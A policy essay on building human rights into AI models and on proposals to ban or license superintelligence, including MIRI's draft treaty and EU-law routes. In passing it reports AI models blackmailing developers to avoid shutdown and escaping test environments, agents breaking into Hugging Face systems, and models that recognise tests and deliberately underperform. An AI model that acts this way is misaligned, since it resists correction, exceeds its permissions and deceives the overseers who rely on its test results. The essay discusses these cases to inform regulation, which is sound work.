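Anthropic trains Claude on a written "constitution". The 2023 version drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic (2023) also published a document on training principles that includes an instruction to choose the response that most respects human rights to freedom, equality and fair treatment.

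Mor, Abend and colleagues point out in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that Claude's January 2026 constitution never mentions human rights by name. It does cover values such as privacy and political freedom, and it contains seven absolute prohibitions, including bans on helping to build weapons for mass killing and on undermining Anthropic's oversight of its models. Mor and colleagues, who include Shany, think this list should also cover serious human-rights harms.

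Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude's Constitution*, share Bajgar and Horenovsky's worry that rules fail in unforeseen situations, but they mostly rely on the model's own judgment rather than on predictions of what a court would decide. They also rank human oversight above ethics for now, because training may give a model harmful values that people then need to correct. This is a sensible precaution for human-rights training too, since a system with a mistaken idea of rights could resist correction in the name of protecting them.

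On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The list does not include human rights, although harm minimisation and human agency partly overlap with them.

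Both companies wrote these rules themselves and can change them. Anthropic's constitution also applies only to its mainline models, and the company has specialised models that do not fully fit it. A convention like the one Bajgar and Horenovsky propose would take these choices away from developers, at least for civilian systems.

### Checking that the training worked

Neither company promises that its models follow its rules. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution. OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026). A legal duty to build in human rights would face the same difficulty, because a regulator could confirm that a developer trained its model on thousands of judgments but could not tell from this how the model behaves in a hospital.

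Testing can provide some evidence. If an agent violated someone's rights in 1 of every 1,000 situations, the chance that it would pass 3,000 independent tests without a violation is:

0.999^3,000 ≈ 5%

Passing all 3,000 would therefore be fairly good evidence that the rate is lower. To show the same for a rate of one in a million, the regulator would need about three million tests. The tests would also have to resemble real situations, and the agent must not behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. If the system is more capable than its examiners, they might not notice that a plan violates someone's rights.

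Bajgar and Horenovsky would also make producers liable for violations. A court could then hold a company responsible for deaths in Porto without first establishing how it had trained the agent. This would give developers a reason to do more than the regulator can check. But liability requires that someone discover the harm and that a court can still enforce its judgment, so it offers little protection against a system that has permanently escaped human control.

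## Proposals for binding limits on superintelligence

Governments can still forbid companies to build an AI system when nobody can check that it will respect human rights. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, moved towards this position in his address to the UN Human Rights Council on 7 September 2026. In *HRC63*, the UN's transcript of the speech, Türk (2026) described AI that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off, as "AI that is too powerful".

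The escapes had happened earlier that year. The mention of blackmail probably refers to staged experiments, such as those Anthropic published in 2025, in which models working for an invented company threatened to reveal an executive's affair. The AI Act has no category for AI that is too powerful. Its bans concern what people do with AI, so a model would not be illegal just because it could break out of any data centre in Europe.

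The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* is only partly right to treat Türk's remark as one about capability thresholds, because both of his examples are things a system has done. A weak model might escape from a badly built sandbox, while a very capable one might never try. A limit that applies only after a system has misbehaved would come too late for the systems that worry Türk most.

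Türk asked countries that host AI companies or are part of the supply chain to agree on red lines with independent verification. His open letter a week later was more specific but milder. Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid 'existential risks'* (2026) lists mandatory incident reports, checks on what models can do, and human-rights due diligence. Two days before the letter, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei had called for outside evaluations and more coordination between companies and between governments, and leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him. Türk welcomed this but considered self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient".

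### The main proposals compared

Others have gone further than Türk. In September 2025 two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. A month later the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. In November the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, published a complete draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). Proposals to license advanced AI predate these initiatives.

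| | Red lines | Superintelligence statement | MIRI's draft treaty | Licensing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A use or behaviour on a list that governments still have to agree | Developing superintelligence | Training above 10^24 operations; lighter rules from 10^22 | Training or releasing a model above a set level |
| Duty | Never cross the line | Do not develop it until two conditions are met | Do not train; declare chips; stop some research | Show that the model is safe enough and wait for permission |
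| Verification | An international technical body | Not specified | Inspectors, chip registers, intelligence services, whistleblowers | Tests and inspections by a regulator |
| Enforcement | National penalties under a treaty | Not specified | Sanctions, then sabotage or military force | Fines; refusing or withdrawing the licence |
| Supporters | Over 300 prominent people and 90 organisations | 71,390 signatories by late July 2026 | MIRI, but no government | OpenAI's chief executive and two US senators, all in 2023 |

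Suppose a company in Helsinki plans a training run of 5 × 10^25 operations and hopes to get a model that does AI research better than its own staff. Under the AI Act, the company must notify the Commission and manage the risks, but it does not need permission. Under a licensing law, it would have to apply for a licence first. Under MIRI's proposed treaty, the run would be illegal because it would use 50 times the permitted number of operations. It is unclear whether the other two proposals would allow the run.

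### Red lines without a list

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asks governments to reach an agreement, with working enforcement, by the end of 2026, but they had not done so by early December. The organisers suggested more modest steps for the end of the year, such as a UN resolution or a ministerial statement that opens negotiations.

The call does not say where the lines should be. When a critic on the internet forum LessWrong objected, Segerie, one of the lead organisers, replied that the exact wording is "pretty finicky" and has to come out of a dedicated negotiation. This is a fair description of how diplomats work. The lack of specific limits also helps explain how the call attracted OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's head of information security, as well as Brando Benifei and Sergey Lagodinsky, who helped negotiate the AI Act. But the signatories may disagree once specific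 limits are proposed.

Some of the organisers' examples concern uses, such as letting AI decide on a nuclear launch. Others concern the system itself, and would ban AI that people cannot immediately terminate after losing control of it, or AI that can copy or significantly improve itself "without explicit human authorization". The Helsinki company would not breach this last ban, because its managers would authorise their model to work on its successor, as managers at the leading laboratories already do.

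Before the call, in 2024, a group of Chinese and Western scientists had already agreed in Beijing on a set of red lines for AI behaviour. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* adds that governments should register large training runs and make access to world markets depend on national rules that meet a common standard. The World Economic Forum (2025) gives breaking into computer systems as an example of such a red line. Some sixteen months later, OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face. Companies also pay security testers to break into their systems, so even this simple line would have to cover only unauthorised break-ins, and someone would have to decide who can authorise one.

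### A prohibition with two conditions

The one-sentence superintelligence statement calls for a prohibition on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can do so "safely and controllably" and the public firmly supports it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that the statement's supporters include five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and political figures from the left and the right.

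Neither condition comes with a way to measure it. A scientific consensus is a long way off. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Public support could be measured by an opinion poll, a referendum or a vote in parliament, and the results might differ between countries.

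The statement works as a political demand, but a court could not apply it to anyone. Its background text describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The company in Helsinki could truthfully say that its model is nowhere near this, and might keep saying so until the claim became false.

### The draft treaty

Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that ability, so their proposed treaty sets measurable limits and presumes that anyone who trains a model in breach of them is trying to build superintelligence.

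A new model could use no more than 10^24 operations in training, a tenth of the AI Act's threshold. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, used about three times the proposed limit. For training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, a developer would have to open its code and data to inspection, use only approved techniques, and obtain written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no approval. People could keep using existing models but could not retrain them with more than 10^23 operations.

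To prevent secret training, any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Someone running an undeclared cluster just under the limit at half its maximum speed could break the rule on monitored training in about a week, by performing 10^22 operations, but would need about two years to reach the prohibited level of 10^24.

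Better algorithms would undo this, just as they weaken the AI Act's threshold. If the computing needed falls to a third each year, as an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite suggests, a model that once took 10^24 operations would after four years take:

10^24 ÷ 3^4 ≈ 1.2 × 10^22

Sixteen chips could do that in about nine days. The treaty therefore also bans conducting, publishing or teaching research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It permits work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis.

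The United States and China would run the system together through an Executive Council. If the Council ordered an inspection of a suspicious site, inspectors would have to be given access within 24 hours. But the Council decides by consensus, so either country could veto an inspection of its own laboratories. Scher and colleagues expect each country to also rely on its own intelligence services, and the draft offers asylum to whistleblowers.

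Enforcement would start with measures such as sanctions. As a last resort, a member could sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware, even in a country that had never joined. Scher and colleagues base this on the right to self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and training a model is hard to describe as one. A treaty also cannot remove the rights of states that have not joined it, and the UN Charter takes precedence over other treaties. The Security Council could lawfully authorise force, but any of its five permanent members could veto that.

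One assumption behind the draft may already be out of date. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 did not obviously have the ability to bring superintelligence much closer just by running. They warn that once AI can automate much of AI research, a treaty would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. Anthropic estimates that by August 2026 Claude led about a quarter of the company's research and development. Under such a treaty, inspectors would have to distinguish a model improving a hospital's software from one designing its successor, on the same chips and perhaps on the same day.

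Before MIRI's draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) also borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties to propose a worldwide moratorium. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for MIRI's version does not exist, and suggest starting with measures that build confidence and transparency.

### Permission before training or release

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate that a new agency should license AI above a certain level of capability. Four months later Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system for advanced general-purpose models. Governments already require licences for nuclear power stations, new medicines and landfill sites.

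The timing of a licence matters more than the licence itself. If a company needs permission only before release, it can use a dangerous model in-house indefinitely. Requiring a licence before training closes that gap, but the regulator then has no model to test and can only examine how the developer would contain the model, protect it from theft and test it during training. One solution is to grant permission in stages. A company might get approval for the first 10^25 training operations, and could continue only if tests of the unfinished model found nothing alarming.

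A regulator would need many more people than the AI Office has. Suppose each application takes four experts 20 working days, the Code of Practice's usual minimum for an evaluation. The 36 people in the Office's evaluation unit would form nine teams, each of which could finish 11 applications in a year of 220 working days, for a total of 99. Hundreds of models may soon exceed the AI Act's threshold. With so few staff, the regulator would have to raise the threshold, approve applications after a superficial check or keep companies waiting for years.

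Scher and colleagues reject licensing for a more basic reason. They argue that nobody, including regulators, knows how to make a superintelligent system safe, so a licence could give false comfort. A regulator could refuse every application, but few agencies survive for long if they never approve anything. Critics also worry that licensing protects large companies, which can afford lawyers and long delays, from smaller competitors.

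Some advocates of international oversight want a lighter approach. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, published by the National University of Singapore, proposes an international AI agency that would support common standards for testing, incident reports and monitoring, but would not license every model.

### What governments have offered

The organisers of the red lines call had hoped that the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, would produce a list of red lines. UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026) reports that a month earlier the UN's scientific panel had warned of catastrophic harm from AI, whether people misuse it or it acts by itself. At the Dialogue, Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to agree on how to test systems, measure risk and assign responsibility. Such agreement would not itself oblige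 anyone to stop, but any later limit would depend on it, because countries that test differently will disagree about who has crossed a line.

On 29 September President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is not specifically about superintelligence, because the administration uses the term for all AI, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Its commitments are voluntary. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Auditors can check whether a company follows its own rules but cannot enforce a limit that is missing from them.

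Britain's plan comes closest to a red line. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out Britain's plan to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 is a sensible place to try, because the United States, China and the EU all belong to it, but its members decide by consensus and their declarations are not legally binding. The compact would also have to state what a company must do if it cannot show that it controls its model, because otherwise every developer could sign up to human control without changing what it does.

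The United States and China have agreed on one narrow limit on AI. In 2024 their presidents accepted that people, not AI, must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The agreement suggests that rivals can accept a limit when it is simple and requires neither to give up much. A limit on superintelligence would be complicated and require substantial sacrifices.

### Routes into European law

The most direct route in Europe is a new ban in Article 5 of the AI Act. The Commission would have to propose it, and Parliament and a qualified majority of governments would have to agree. This can happen quickly. The Digital Omnibus, which includes a new ban on non-consensual intimate images, was proposed by the Commission in November 2025 and was law by July 2026.

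A ban on building superintelligence would require changes to the AI Act's scope as well as a new entry in Article 5. Most of the bans in Article 5 apply when someone places a system on the market, puts it into service or uses it. Legislators would have to make the new ban cover development, and create exceptions to the Act's exclusions for research and for testing before release. They could not extend the ban to a defence ministry's own project, because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states.

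A company could also challenge the ban's legal basis. The AI Act relies mainly on the EU's power to improve the single market. In *Swedish Match* (2004), the Court of Justice accepted that this power can support an outright ban. It upheld the prohibition on selling snus, an oral tobacco, partly because national rules had begun to differ. A model that nobody intends to sell has a weaker connection to the market. The EU could argue that chips, cloud services and research contracts cross borders, and that separate national bans would divide the market for them. If that argument failed, the EU could use a reserve power in the treaties, but only if all 27 governments agreed.

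Article 51 offers a quicker but weaker route. The Commission can change the compute threshold by itself unless Parliament or the governments object, normally within three months. It can also add benchmarks and indicators. For example, a benchmark that tests whether a model can copy itself to other computers could bring a dangerous model under the systemic-risk rules even if its training took little computing power. The provider would then have to assess and reduce the risk, but the Commission cannot use Article 51 to forbid the model.

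Article 112 requires the Commission to assess once a year whether the list of bans needs to change, and to send its findings to Parliament and the governments. This review gives supporters of a limit a fixed occasion to present their evidence, but the Commission does not have to propose anything. Citizens can put more pressure on the Commission through a European citizens' initiative. If a million people from at least seven EU countries sign one, the Commission must respond publicly, though it can still refuse. The superintelligence statement has so far attracted about 70,000 signatures worldwide.

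Countries outside the EU would need a different instrument, such as a protocol to the Council of Europe's AI treaty.

### One limit in plain words

Suppose the Commission proposed this text for Article 5:

> Nobody may train, use or release an AI model that can, without human help, copy itself to computers outside its developer's control and keep running there when people try to shut it down.

It covers much of what Türk described, and most people would understand it. Almost every part of it would still cause arguments in court.

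"Can" is the hardest word. If a model succeeds in 2% of its attempts, the chance that it fails all 50 attempts in a test is:

0.98^50 ≈ 36%

In more than a third of such tests, the developer would honestly report that the model could not copy itself. Once thousands of copies were at work, some would probably succeed in copying themselves if they tried. The result also depends on the tools the testers provide, so better tools released next year could give the same model an ability it lacked in the test.

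The phrase "without human help" is meant to exclude ordinary work. Engineers already ask agents to install software on rented servers, and that software may include an AI model. But a criminal could give an agent one short instruction and leave the rest to it, so the law would have to define how much human help is enough to exempt a case.

The shutdown provision would be difficult to apply to models that anyone can download, because their developers lose control upon release and no one can switch off every copy. Taken literally, the text might ban the open release of any model that can rent a server and transfer a file, including some that pose little danger. If legislators exempted open models, developers could avoid the ban by releasing their most dangerous models openly.

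The word "train" raises a problem of timing, because a developer finds out what a model can do only after at least partly training it. The developer could therefore break the law before anyone could know. Article 49 of the EU Charter requires criminal offences to be clear enough for people to foresee what is punishable, so a prison sentence for training a model that unexpectedly proved able to escape would be hard to defend.

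Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit capabilities, and chose compute only because nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. The two approaches could be combined. The amount of compute used could determine which developers must test their models during training, and the test results could determine who must stop. The offence would then be to continue training after a failed test, or not to test at all, and a developer can know whether it has done either. Lawmakers could also set the limit well below the level of capability that is dangerous, for instance at a single successful escape from a weakly defended test network, though this would also stop some harmless models.

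This version still depends on an honest test. A model that recognised the test and deliberately failed to escape would pass.

### Whether a ban would respect human rights

A ban would restrict several rights besides the freedom of research in Article 13 of the EU Charter. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights protects the freedom necessary for scientific research and everyone's right to benefit from scientific progress. China has ratified that treaty, while the United States has only signed it. Article 16 of the Charter protects the freedom to conduct a business.

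None of these rights is absolute. The Charter protects scientific freedom, but Article 3 completely bans one application of science, the reproductive cloning of human beings. The freedom to conduct a business is weaker still. In *Sky Österreich* (2013), the Court of Justice let the EU require a broadcaster to give its competitors short extracts of football matches almost for free, and said that public authorities may limit this freedom in many ways in the public interest.

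Under Article 52 of the Charter, a restriction on a right must have a basis in law and leave the essence of the right intact. It must also be proportionate, meaning that it genuinely serves a legitimate aim, goes no further than necessary and does no more harm than good. Protecting people's lives is a legitimate aim. Whether a law meets the other conditions depends on exactly what it forbids.

The limit on self-copying has a good chance of surviving a legal challenge because it leaves researchers free to study almost everything else and lets companies sell any model that passes the tests. An opponent would say that strict containment achieves the same with less interference, but regulators could answer that containment failed at one of the world's best-funded laboratories in 2026. Uncertainty about the danger would not by itself make the limit unlawful. In *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), the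 EU's lower court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed although scientists disagreed about the risk to people. The court did require that the risk be more than purely hypothetical and that the authorities have a proper scientific assessment. Tests in which models copy themselves would be much better evidence of such a risk than a survey of researchers' fears.

MIRI's treaty would be harder to justify in an EU court. It would also restrict free expression by stopping researchers from publishing or teaching certain ideas, and it proposes interviewing researchers and checking where they work. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice struck down a law that made telephone companies store data about everyone's calls, because it interfered seriously with privacy and was not limited to what was strictly necessary. A register of several thousand AI researchers is much narrower,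 but judges would still want to know who can see it, how long the authorities keep it and how a researcher can challenge a decision to forbid their work. Under the draft, researchers can ask the treaty's technical body where the boundaries are, but they cannot appeal to a court.

Scher and colleagues want a halt that might last decades, because nobody knows how long the safety research will take. An EU court would find it easier to accept a ban that lapses after, say, five years unless Parliament renews it on fresh evidence. But such a ban could lapse because politicians have lost interest, even though the danger remains.

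### Rival states and hidden projects

A ban in one country might move the work elsewhere. Scher and colleagues accept this objection, and estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An EU ban would achieve even less, since few of the leading developers are European, and a company in Helsinki could do its training run in Texas. This also weakens the legal case for an EU-only ban, because a measure that hardly reduces the danger is harder to justify as proportionate.

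The Elders' *Governments must act now*, a declaration by former presidents and prime ministers, Nobel laureates and AI leaders, rejects geopolitical competition as an excuse for not regulating. This position is right for product rules, since Europe can protect its own patients and job applicants whatever China does. It is less convincing for a ban on superintelligence, because one successful project anywhere could endanger everyone. A better argument for a ban is that neither the United States nor China gains from winning a race to build something it cannot control. Both governments would have to believe this, however, and Washington has rejected centralised international control over AI.

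Each side would also have to believe that the other was not cheating. Chips make this easier because data centres with 100,000 of them need so much power and space that states can hardly hide them. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites with 10,000 chips, but are unsure about sites with fewer than 1,000. Inspectors have done comparable work under the Chemical Weapons Convention, overseeing the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes.

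Nerve agent is gone once it is destroyed, but a stolen AI model fits on a few hard drives, which makes limits on models harder to verify. A ban on research is harder still to verify, because a handful of people can come up with a good idea without a data centre. Scher and colleagues hope to track the people who matter most, perhaps hundreds of the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the top companies. That count becomes less reliable every year as models take over more of the research those people used to do, so a verification system designed around chips and experts would work best if governments adopted it soon.

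### Lost benefits and present harms

A ban could also cost lives, if superintelligence would have cured diseases. Suppose it would prevent half of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year, and that building it now carries a 10% risk of killing all 8.2 billion people. The expected loss from building it now is 820 million lives. Each year of delay costs 30 million. If waiting removed the risk entirely, a pause would save lives on balance for up to:

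820 ÷ 30 ≈ 27 years

If waiting only reduced the risk from 10% to 9%, the limit would be less than three years. Scher and colleagues report the 10% as a common estimate, but the other figures are invented. The calculation also leaves out future generations, and including them would strengthen the case for waiting. Still, the example shows that the case for a long pause depends on how much the pause would reduce the risk, as well as on how large the risk is. Someone who thinks the risk is high can still oppose a long pause if they doubt that safety research would make much progress during it.

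Narrower systems could provide some of the benefits in the meantime. MIRI's proposed treaty would let people keep using existing models and allow exceptions for medical technology and self-driving cars. The right to share in scientific progress does not entitle anyone to the fastest possible progress regardless of the risk.

Another group of critics fears that talk of superintelligence distracts from people AI already harms. The red lines campaign provides some evidence for this. Its organisers report that the same six subjects came up at every workshop: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. Discrimination is not among them. The Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* reports that participants at a separate meeting in Geneva insisted that red lines must draw on the knowledge of affected communities.

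Türk addresses both. In the same speech he raises AI's effects on employment, democracy and the environment, and his office has recommended independent risk assessments that involve the people affected, according to a summary by the University of Padova Human Rights Centre. Some oversight measures would serve both purposes. An inspector with access to a company's models can look for bias as well as signs of escape, and a duty to report incidents can cover both.

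Money and political attention are harder to share. The Digital Omnibus added a ban that was easy to explain and postponed the high-risk rules that would protect job applicants. A ban on superintelligence could become part of a similar bargain that delays those rules even further.
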